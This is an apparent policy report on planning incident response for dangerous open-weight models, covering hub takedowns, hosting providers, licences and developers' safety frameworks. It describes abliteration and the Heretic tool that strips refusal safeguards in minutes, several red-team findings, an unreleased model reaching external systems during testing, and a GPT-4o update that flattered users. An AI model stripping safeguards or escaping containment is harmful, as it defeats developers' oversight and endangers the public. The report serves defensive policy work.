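# Pre-planned versus improvised incident response for harmful open-weight models

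## What is an incident response plan, and why do open weights make one hard to write?

An incident response plan is a document that sets out in advance how an organisation will confirm a harmful event, limit the damage and recover. Computer security teams write such plans for break-ins and data theft. AI developers have a similar need, because they may learn only after release that a model can help someone carry out an attack. They can then restrict or switch off most commercial AI products, but they cannot do this to copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

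A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on its own servers and lets customers use the models over the internet. OpenAI does the same with its main models but has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have published weights for their own models. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Most of these releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

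Developers usually publish open-weight models by uploading the files to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes them. Hugging Face is the best known. Many users then upload derivatives, which are versions they have trained further on new data (fine-tuning), compressed to run on a smaller machine, or merged with another model. Allowing this kind of adaptation is much of the reason for releasing weights openly. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of adapting models for minority languages and medical note-taking. But adaptation can also remove protections, sometimes by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing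 its performance on tasks.

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards through abliteration, which means editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The usual method compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, isolates the difference, and deletes that component from the weights, with no retraining. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The edit has become routine, though many of these models may be too weak to endanger anyone.

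How much a stripped model matters depends on its uplift, the extra ability to do harm that it gives someone beyond the tools they already had. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Public Safety* (2024) used the internet as its baseline and concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, offered uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025, however, several companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. In OpenAI's own tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A test score does not prove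 that a novice could use the answers. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well in the same comparison, and when several open models have the same ability, withdrawing one of them changes little.

### The phases of a response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. Its 2012 edition described the work as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and lessons feed back at every point. NIST made the change because incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and usually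 over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new functions map onto the old phases, but the old phases make it easier to see where control of the system matters.

| Phase | What responders do | What control they need |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Write the policy and plan, assign roles, hold exercises | None over the model itself |
| Detect and analyse | Watch for signs of trouble, check reports, declare an incident | Access to usage records for monitoring; for testing, a copy of the model is enough |
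| Contain | Keep the incident from spreading | Power to isolate or shut down every affected system |
| Recover | Remove the cause, restore systems, confirm that they work | Power to replace the faulty version wherever it runs |

Containment depends most heavily on control. Nelson and colleagues' examples include quarantining malicious software, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and authorising an internet provider to act against a flood of hostile traffic. In each example, someone can reach the affected system.

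Open weights also make misuse harder to detect. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could ban and report the accounts because the model ran on a system the company oversees. A developer of open weights cannot see what people do with a copy on their own hardware, so it will probably learn of misuse from outsiders, if at all.

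It is also hard to say what counts as an incident. NIST, following a 2014 US law, defines one as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The discovery that a published model has a dangerous ability fits this definition poorly, because nobody has broken into anything and the file works exactly as it did on the day of release. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to declare an incident when events meet criteria they have already defined. For an open-weight model, somebody has to choose those criteria from scratch, and it is unclear whether a test result should be enough or whether responders should wait for evidence of misuse.

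### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Such changes, which range from limits on users to a full shutdown, are called deployment corrections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.

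A hub can delist a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusal training is built into the weights, but it is not much harder to remove. NTIA cited researchers who removed it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. Even methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to Tse and colleagues. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data works better, but developers make that choice long before any incident. Bengio and colleagues put it at ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences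 that developers add later, though it may weaken useful abilities.

Finally, the developer of an open model can only publish a fixed version and hope that people install it, whereas the host of a closed model can update it for everyone at once. Well-meaning users may eventually install the corrected version, but an attacker has good reason to keep the older one because it is more useful to them.

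Not everyone can use a dangerous open-weight model as soon as it is released, because the largest ones need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model, which ordinary users can then run without doing any of the difficult work themselves.

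Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and a developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. If a model turns out to belong there after release, suspension is no longer possible, and they say that mitigation must move to "ecosystem-level responses". An incident response plan for open weights is hard to write mainly because it assigns tasks to hubs, hosting firms, governments and strangers who have built on the model, whereas a company's ordinary plan assigns them to its own staff and contractors. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations cooperating on an incident are usually "peers without authority over each other", and in an open-weights incident these peers would do most of the containment.

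### Model X, and four states of preparedness

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. Such cases are common in this field. For example, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* includes two hypothetical scenarios, on the grounds that the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, both government bodies that test advanced models, now treat such an event as a credible concern.

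A company releases Model X on day 0 by uploading its weights to a hub in another country. In the company's own tests, the model refused dangerous requests. Derivatives appear within days. A pseudonymous uploader has abliterated one of them, removing its tendency to refuse, and then trained it further on specialist material. On day 40 an outside evaluator tests this copy and finds that people with no training do far better at a dangerous task with it than with only a search engine. The evaluator knows of no attack that used the copy, and writes to the company.

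In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and obtained material on bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply by the time CBS News reported the finding. Mindgard did not measure whether the material would help a novice, so it did not demonstrate uplift, but the lack of a reply shows how an outside warning can stall at the first step.

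If the company has no plan, the evaluator's message may sit in a support inbox until someone notices it, and the staff must work out who should handle the problem before they can start on it. They may still respond well if the right people happen to be available.

A written incident response plan names in advance the person who receives the report, the person who leads, and the finding that triggers action. It may include a playbook, a set of concrete steps for a particular situation. But a plan can be wrong without anyone noticing. The named lead may have left, or a procedure may depend on a model hub whose staff have never heard of it.

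Rehearsing the plan exposes such faults. Nelson and colleagues recommend practising procedures periodically to check their accuracy and train staff, with suppliers and other third parties taking part. For Model X, the most important third party is the hub, because a company that practises alone tests only the steps it can carry out by itself.

Practice does not give a company legal authority. However well the company rehearses its removal request, the hub may still decline. Someone with legal power could compel removal, at least within one jurisdiction. But a government may have that power without a plan for using it, so the four conditions do not always build on one another. Legal power also does not reach every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the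 right chokepoints.

An organisation that says it "has a plan" could mean any of the last three conditions, and even the best prepared will improvise. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggest writing them for the most common incidents and for urgent, important tasks. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face's response to an intrusion in July 2026 involved both improvisation and planning. Its team switched to a self-hosted model when commercial ones refused to analyse the attack, and afterwards advised others to keep such a fallback ready. How much planning improves the outcome is a separate, empirical question.

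### The first 72 hours

Suppose the evaluator's message arrives at hour 0. The decisions below adapt the steps that Nelson and colleagues recommend for any incident, such as validating the report, preserving evidence and notifying those affected. The timings are illustrative.

| Hours | Decision | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Who leads the response? | The company, the hub and the evaluator each hold part of the evidence, and none can give orders to the others |
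| 0–12 | What evidence should responders save? | If the hub deletes the copy, its upload history and download counts may go too |
| 0–24 | Is the finding sound enough to act on? | A full trial with novices could take weeks, and a quick repeat of the tests gives weaker evidence |
| 12–24 | Does the danger come from the copy or from Model X itself? | If Model X already holds the ability, other people can make the same modification |
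| 12–36 | Should the hub remove the copy, similar derivatives, or Model X as well? | Wider removal disrupts people who use the model lawfully |
| 24–48 | Which governments and defenders need to know? | The company, the hub and the uploader may answer to different laws |
| 24–72 | What should the public hear? | A warning precise enough to help defenders also tells attackers which file to look for |
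| 48–72 | Should the company delay its next release? | The next model may share the flaw, but the company loses ground to competitors while it checks |
| By 72 | What would end the incident? | Copies will remain in circulation whatever the responders do |

Several of these decisions conflict. Early removal limits new downloads, but it may alert the uploader and destroy evidence of who else has the file. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in ordinary incidents, between recovering quickly and watching the attacker for longer, and leave the choice to the responders' judgement. The question of soundness is probably the hardest. If a company waits for a full trial, the copy stays on the hub for weeks, but if it acts on a quick repeat, it may take a model away from thousands of users over a false alarm.

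Existing guidance has no good answer for the last row. An ordinary incident ends when responders have restored the affected systems and met the recovery plan's criteria for completion. For Model X there is no earlier state to restore. The company would have to choose a substitute, perhaps that the main hubs no longer carry the copy and that defenders against this particular attack have had time to adjust, knowing that the file is still in circulation.

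## Which response steps still work after the weights are public?

One of the most detailed response frameworks for AI models excludes open-weight models. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what the developer of an advanced model could do when a danger is discovered after release. It focuses on models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and states that its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. A later summary in Tech Policy Press (2024) calls a developer's ability to use these tools on public weights "minimal or non-existent".

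Both statements are true of the developer's controls, but some parts of the framework never depended on those controls, and others pass to whoever hosts a copy of the model.

### A framework for closed models

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four stages from NIST's 2012 guide. During preparation, the developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, sets the triggers for action, names the people who may decide, and agrees fallback arrangements with customers who depend on the model. During monitoring and analysis, it watches how people use the model, retests it at intervals, and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it alerts the authorities, judges how severe the incident is, and applies a correction. During recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, decides whether to restore service, and reviews what went wrong.

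One of their examples shows where this process fails for open weights. The threat is a model that makes biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, limits access to a short list of safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem. A company that has published its weights can adopt the same trigger and call the same meeting, but it can't restrict access to copies people have already downloaded or move those users to an older model.

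The corrections come in five groups:

- User restrictions block particular people or admit only approved ones. Nobody needs an account to run a downloaded file, so the developer has nothing to block. A hub can still restrict who downloads the model from then on.
- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users or applications. They fail completely on a private copy, where the owner's hardware sets the only limit.
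- Capability restrictions include shortening the model's working memory, filtering its outputs, preventing fine-tuning and training a dangerous skill out of it. Whoever holds the weights can ignore all of these.
- Use-case restrictions forbid certain applications, such as those where a failure could cost lives. An open-weight developer can write the same ban into its licence, but it cannot see who breaks it.
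- Shutdown covers withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the servers, destroying the model, and banning redeployment until an independent review approves it. After open release, withdrawal shrinks to delisting. A ban on further releases still works, because it applies to weights that nobody outside the company has yet.

All five corrections work again wherever a company hosts the model for other people. If a cloud firm runs Model X, the invented example from the previous section, and sells access to it, the firm can block a customer, filter the outputs or switch the model off. The host then has the controls the developer used to have, but only over its own copy.

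### How quickly safeguards come off

Responders have little time to act. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice tested altered versions of open models from Meta and Google, and The Irish Times reprinted the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, using Heretic, a publicly available program that automates abliteration. The altered Llama answered a question the original had refused, about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave advice on a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

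Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that this once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

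The two totals are Weidmann's own count, and an independent survey points to fewer models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face and counted original altered models separately from repackaged copies. It found about 338 new originals a month in the four and a half months after Heretic appeared, or roughly 1,500 in all. Heretic accounted for a little over half of them in the periods the survey reports. Both sources show a sharp rise in production, which 10a Labs put at about 89 new originals a month before Heretic. The Irish Times gives no breakdown of Weidmann's figures, but his total covers about two more months than the survey and may include repackaged copies.

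The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a separate pilot benchmark in which abliterated models also had almost no safeguards left. However, neither the newspaper's tests nor Mindgard's test of Kimi 2.6 measured uplift.

Weidmann's 90 minutes matters more for a response plan than his download count, because no team could confirm a danger and act on it before the first altered copy appeared. The remaining steps can only slow the spread of such copies or make them less useful to an attacker.

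### Seven steps that remain

The timings below are illustrative, and run from the moment the outside evaluator reports the dangerous copy of Model X.

| Step | Who must act | How soon | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | Evaluator, developer, AI safety institute | First results within days | Nobody directly |
| Preserve evidence | Hub, hosting firms, developer | Within hours, before any deletion | Nobody at first, though it may identify the uploader |
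| Remove files and derivatives | Every hub that carries them | Within a day or two | Casual users who have no copy yet |
| Stop hosted copies | Cloud and inference providers | Within a day of confirmation | People who lack the hardware to run the model |
| Withdraw the licence | Developer | Days to announce, far longer to enforce | Companies that obey licences |
| Withhold the next version | Developer | Immediately | People waiting for a stronger model from the same company |
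| Tell governments and defenders | Evaluator and developer | Within a day, before any public warning | Possibly people who already hold the file |

An evaluator's findings are easier to confirm when the weights are open, because any competent laboratory can download a copy of Model X and repeat the work without depending on the developer for access, as outside testers of a closed model must. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers simulate tampering by fine-tuning or editing the model to find out the worst it can do. Ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the harm it could cause. They also recommend comparing the model with existing tools and rival models.

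Responders to Model X would need the first test to decide whether to remove the original as well as the evaluator's copy, and the second to decide whether removing either would help much. A company that ran these tests before release can compare the results in days, but one that didn't has to build them during the emergency.

Deleting a page may destroy the hub's own evidence, but some records survive elsewhere. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, relies on a program that has recorded download totals and other public information about models on Hugging Face every day since July 2025. 10a Labs had listed 936 repackaged models from the account Triangle104 before the account and its models vanished from Hugging Face. Outside records like these show what existed and how popular it was, but to learn who downloaded it, responders would need the hub's private logs, if it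 keeps any.

### Removing copies from hubs

When a hub deletes one file, other versions of the model usually remain. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions of altered models, or about 2.4 for each original. The compressed versions are often easier to use than the originals. The most copied account, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, which other accounts had turned into about 1,800 compressed versions.

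Copies also move to other sites. Ollama, for example, is a separate registry from which a user can install a model with one command. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use altered models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed its copy of Model X and Ollama did not, many of the people building applications on the model might never notice.

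The hub has to find the derivatives before it can remove them. *The ATOM Report* traces them through a Hugging Face label that records a model's parent. This works when the uploader has filled in the label correctly, but an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin could leave the label blank. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of 6.3% of the entries it collected, most of which were repackaged models with custom names and no record of a parent. Tse and colleagues describe other ways to trace a model, such as inferring its ancestry from the weights or hiding a watermark in them before release, but a determined person can defeat both.

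A hub could act efficiently by contacting the few accounts that make many of the compressed copies. The 10a Labs survey found at least 1,055 accounts that strip safeguards, most of which had published a single altered model, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three converts tens of thousands of models of every sort, and only 6% of its output is altered models. Such an operator might agree to skip a dangerous model if the hub asked. A plan that named these accounts in advance would save time, although others could take over the work.

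10a Labs concludes that taking down an original model does not meaningfully reduce its availability. This may well be true, but 10a Labs inferred it from how widely copies had spread and did not measure how hard a model was to find before and after a takedown. It reports that copies of Triangle104's models persist elsewhere but does not count them, and it used a language model to classify the survey entries, with no human check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more positive assessment of removal as a barrier to casual users. The two positions are compatible, since a casual user may give up after one failed search even if a copy still exists.

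### Stopping hosted copies

*Deployment corrections* excludes open models from its main framework, but an appendix considers what companies that rent out computing power could do about them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that most large-scale AI runs on clusters owned by cloud providers, because big models need the memory of many chips and data centres are usually the cheapest place to run them. A provider could therefore help identify who is running a dangerous open model, work out which original it came from, and switch it off. They compare this with shutting down the servers behind anonymous websites that sell illegal drugs.

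In a 2023 appendix, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line between compute providers and law enforcement, a playbook that providers share with developers and regulators, and identity checks on customers who rent unusual amounts of computing power. Their example is a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. A small group running one copy of Model X for itself would need far fewer chips, so the check would probably miss it. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that tracing an incident back to a provider takes forensic work, and that providers need better ways to verify what their customers are running. The appendix only proposes these steps, so it doesn't show that providers are ready to take them.

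Inference providers, which run models on their own or rented machines and sell the answers, are in a stronger position because they know which model they are serving and can withdraw it in minutes. Some of them deliberately offer altered models. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, which commissioned an altered version of a model from the French company Mistral and also sells an altered version of one of Z.AI's GLM models. If Venice stopped serving a model, every application that relied on Venice for it would lose access at once. But other accounts had already repackaged the commissioned model 73 times on Hugging Face, and anyone with one of those files could keep using it without Venice.

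How much providers can achieve depends largely on the model's size. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card without a provider. Frontier open models are much larger, and people often have to rent machines to run them. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, providers may be able to block casual use of them until smaller models catch up.

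### The licence and the next version

Withdrawing the licence is the weakest of the developer's remaining options. Whether a developer can cancel rights already granted depends on the licence's wording, and a very permissive licence may give it nothing to enforce. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that licences with few conditions are losing share to licences with an acceptable-use policy. More developers therefore have terms they could invoke.

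However, Tse and colleagues report that re-uploaded derivatives do not reliably preserve the original licence restrictions, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their source. Someone planning an attack will ignore the licence anyway. Withdrawal matters more to lawful businesses, including cloud and inference providers, because it gives them a clear reason to stop hosting the model even if no law requires it.

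The developer has full control over the next version. Pausing it prevents the company from publishing a stronger model with the same flaw and leaves time to find out how Model X got through testing, though it does nothing about existing copies of Model X. Casper and colleagues favour staged release, in which a developer starts with limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the company offered wider access through an interface, and it published the weights last.

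O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that pauses out of caution may lose customers to less cautious ones. They were writing about closed models, but the problem is at least as serious for open ones. If a competitor publishes the weights of a similarly capable model a month later, people who wanted the stronger model will use the competitor's instead.

### Telling governments and defenders

Warnings to defenders can work even against someone who already has the file, whereas every step so far tries to keep people from getting it. O'Brien and colleagues tell developers to alert the relevant agencies and industry partners immediately, and suggest two existing cybersecurity channels. Information sharing and analysis centres are non-profits through which companies share threat intelligence. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives the makers of affected products time to fix a flaw before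 the public hears of it.

Their paper includes an invented case that fits open weights better than their caveat might suggest. Thieves leak the weights of a powerful model, and users of the leaked model learn to break through the filters on a second company's closed model. Nobody tries to recall the leaked file. The second company withdraws its model, tells regulators and competitors, obtains a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better detection systems. It restores service once its tests show the defences hold. Public weights help here because defenders can study the same model the attackers have.

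The same approach could work for Model X if the attack has to pass through something that defenders control. If the model finds flaws in software, the software's maker can patch them. If it helps with pathogens, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders more strictly, and Tse and colleagues list such checks among the measures that make a society more resilient. Defenders can do much less with a warning when an attack uses common materials and needs no supplier's cooperation.

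Defenders also have to receive the warning. Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its results with the Financial Times. Altered models were already common, so the delay probably did little harm, but an evaluator with a new and serious finding about Model X would need to know whom to notify.

### What earlier removal would prevent

A calculation with invented figures shows how much speed matters when a hub removes Model X. Suppose downloads start at 20,000 a day and decay with a time constant of 20 days, so the daily rate falls to about 37% of its previous level every 20 days. On day *t* the rate is 20,000 × e^(−*t*/20). If nobody intervenes, the expected total is the starting rate times the time constant, or 20,000 × 20 = 400,000 downloads. The number still to come after day *t* is 400,000 × e^(−*t*/20), and removal on that day prevents at most that many.

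| Day of removal | Downloads that have already happened | Downloads prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 118,100 (30%) | 281,900 |
| 41 | 348,500 (87%) | 51,500 |
| 61 | 381,100 (95%) | 18,900 |

The evaluator reports the problem on day 40. A company and a hub that have prepared together might remove the model on day 41, while an unprepared pair might argue for three weeks and remove it on day 61. The delay allows about 32,600 more downloads, or 8% of the total. Planning can prevent those, but many more downloads happen before anyone knows there is a problem. Finding the danger in the first week would have prevented more than five times as many downloads as the fastest possible response on day 41.

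The result depends heavily on how quickly downloads decline. If the same 400,000 downloads were spread over a longer period, with a time constant of 60 days, removal on day 41 would prevent about 202,000 of them. The altered copy has its own download curve, which starts later than Model X's. If its uploader posted it on day 30 and interest faded at the original rate, 58% of its downloads would still be to come on day 41, but only 21% on day 61. Quick action therefore matters more for a new derivative than for the model it came from.

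The calculation leaves out mirrors, which are copies of the file on other sites. Some people the hub turns away will look elsewhere, and if a third of all those turned away find a copy, removal on day 41 prevents about 34,000 downloads instead of 51,500. The number of downloads also differs from the number of people who have the file, because one company's automated systems may fetch it hundreds of times and one person may download it once and share it with a whole forum. The same problem applies to Weidmann's 13 million downloads.

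The figures also don't show who already has the model. People who follow new releases closely, including skilled ones with bad intentions, are likely to be among the first 348,500 downloads, so removal is more likely to stop casual users. Stopping casual users still matters, because uplift is greatest for people who could not have managed without the model. But removal stops them only until someone who kept the file uploads it under another name.

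## Do developers who release weights have a response plan?

Developers have published much more about how they decide whether to release a model than about what they would do if that decision turned out to be wrong. Most of the published material is in frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and promise safeguards if a model has them. Incident response plans are usually internal, so outsiders know them only from short descriptions. Of the ten developers compared below, Z.AI comes closest to publishing a plan for dangerous weights already in circulation, but much of what it has described works only on models it hosts itself.

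### Frameworks written for the release decision

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The twelve companies include OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI are not among them, though Z.AI has since published a framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

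Most of these frameworks contain conditional promises. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability, one that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Incident response is not among the nine common elements METR identified in the frameworks. Eleven of the twelve companies promise to protect model weights from theft, and all twelve promise measures against misuse of deployed models, such as limits on access. Once a company publishes its weights, it has nothing left to protect from theft and can no longer control access. Nine companies also set conditions for halting a deployment, but for an open-weight model these help only before the upload.

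METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing their own, would bar developers that adopt it from publishing the weights of any model that significantly improves non-experts' chances of making chemical or biological weapons able to kill more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this threshold if it performs like Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on biology tests, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. Later evidence could also show that a model the developer had judged safe and already published is above the threshold, and a ban on release would then be too late to help.

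Some frameworks anticipate a dangerous release by another company, but they respond by loosening their own requirements. METR's template exempts a model from the rules against theft if a more capable open-weight model is already on the market. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. But if Model X turned out to be dangerous, its developer's rivals could cite it as grounds for releasing something similar.

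### What ten developers have made public

The table covers five things that a responder to Model X would want to know. It draws on the companies' own documents, METR's survey, and a 2025 review of incident reporting by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. "Not found" means these sources contain no such statement, though the company may have an unpublished plan. A dash means the sources don't support a finding either way.

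| Developer | Trigger for reopening a release decision | Who decides | Steps for weights already released | Notification | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New evidence that undermines its acceptance of the risk, for models under EU law | Response leads, without job titles | Not found | Reports to authorities when the law requires it | Drill not found, but it has reversed a real GPT-4o update |
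| Meta | A major incident or other material change, with open releases in scope | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk, for deployment | – | Reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | – |
| Google | – | Oversight provisions, role – | – | Aims to tell authorities about certain severe risks | – |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA | – | Oversight provisions, role – | – | – | – |
| Z.AI | Emergency thresholds, with no values given | An incident commander | Calls for "ecosystem-level responses" | 24-hour protocol with government contacts | One full live drill within a year |
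| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not found | Not found | Not found | Chinese rules on illegal content and misuse | Not found |
| Mistral, Moonshot | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

OpenAI's trigger is the most precise. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The company also records in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might fail. For Model X, such a record might state that the company accepted the risk because untrained people did no better with the model than with a search engine. The evaluator's message on day 40 would then contradict a written assumption, so the staff would not have to first argue about whether it mattered.

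OpenAI limits that duty to models within the framework's scope that are subject to the EU AI Act. Separately, it considers every six months whether to update its reports, but only for its most capable models. An open-weight model can stay in wide use long after its developer has released something better, so this regular review would probably miss it. When OpenAI does reassess a model, it promises an updated report, which leaves open what it would do about copies outside its control.

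The same document describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan but does not publish it. Staff use the plan to decide whether an event is an incident, how severe it is, and which teams to tell. OpenAI expects warnings from its own monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The off-platform reviews matter most for open weights, because OpenAI cannot monitor private copies. The framework does not discuss open weights, though OpenAI says its safeguards take account of how it distributes a model.

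These arrangements may change soon. OpenAI is preparing a new version of its separate Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It began the work after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, a containment problem that has little to do with published weights.

Meta is clearer about who makes decisions and which releases its policy covers. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk the power to approve a deployment, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The framework explicitly covers open releases, and Meta commits to revising a model's published risk report promptly after a major incident. Meta also says it runs a global incident response programme that picks up incidents from inside and outside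 the company. The people who approve a release would not necessarily run the response to Model X, but the evaluator could write to them.

In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's independent board would have authority over the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). That could make it harder for a product team to loosen the criteria. But a board is poorly suited to handling the first 72 hours of an emergency unless it has already delegated the decisions.

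### Two companies' accounts of their emergency plans

The Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Anthropic. It also looked for commitments to notify a government when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had a broad one, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, the institute pointed to Chinese rules that require providers to remove illegal content and report it. Those rules concern the companies' services and would not obviously apply to a dangerous ability in a downloaded model. The institute's findings on incident reporting do not address open weights.

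Several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A signatory that received the evaluator's report on Model X would therefore have a channel for passing it on to the others. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how the agreement works in practice.

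The most informative evidence comes from OpenAI's and Z.AI's answers to the institute's survey. OpenAI said it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. It also said it could roll back a model worldwide or restrict its functions, and cited as proof its reversal of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Z.AI reported seven capabilities. Four concerned rolling back a deployed model, which it said it could do worldwide within 12 hours, or tightening a model's safeguards. It said it had tested both within the past year. The other three were a live emergency drill, a documented plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific risks.

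Only the commander, the roster and the list of government contacts would carry over to Model X, since a rollback corrects only the service on Z.AI's own machines. A company that has tested these three in a drill will probably lose less time in the first hours. It is unclear whether the drill included an open-weight scenario. A team that has only practised restoring an earlier version could discover during a real emergency that its main tool has no effect on downloaded copies. Both companies' accounts are also self-reported.

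### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

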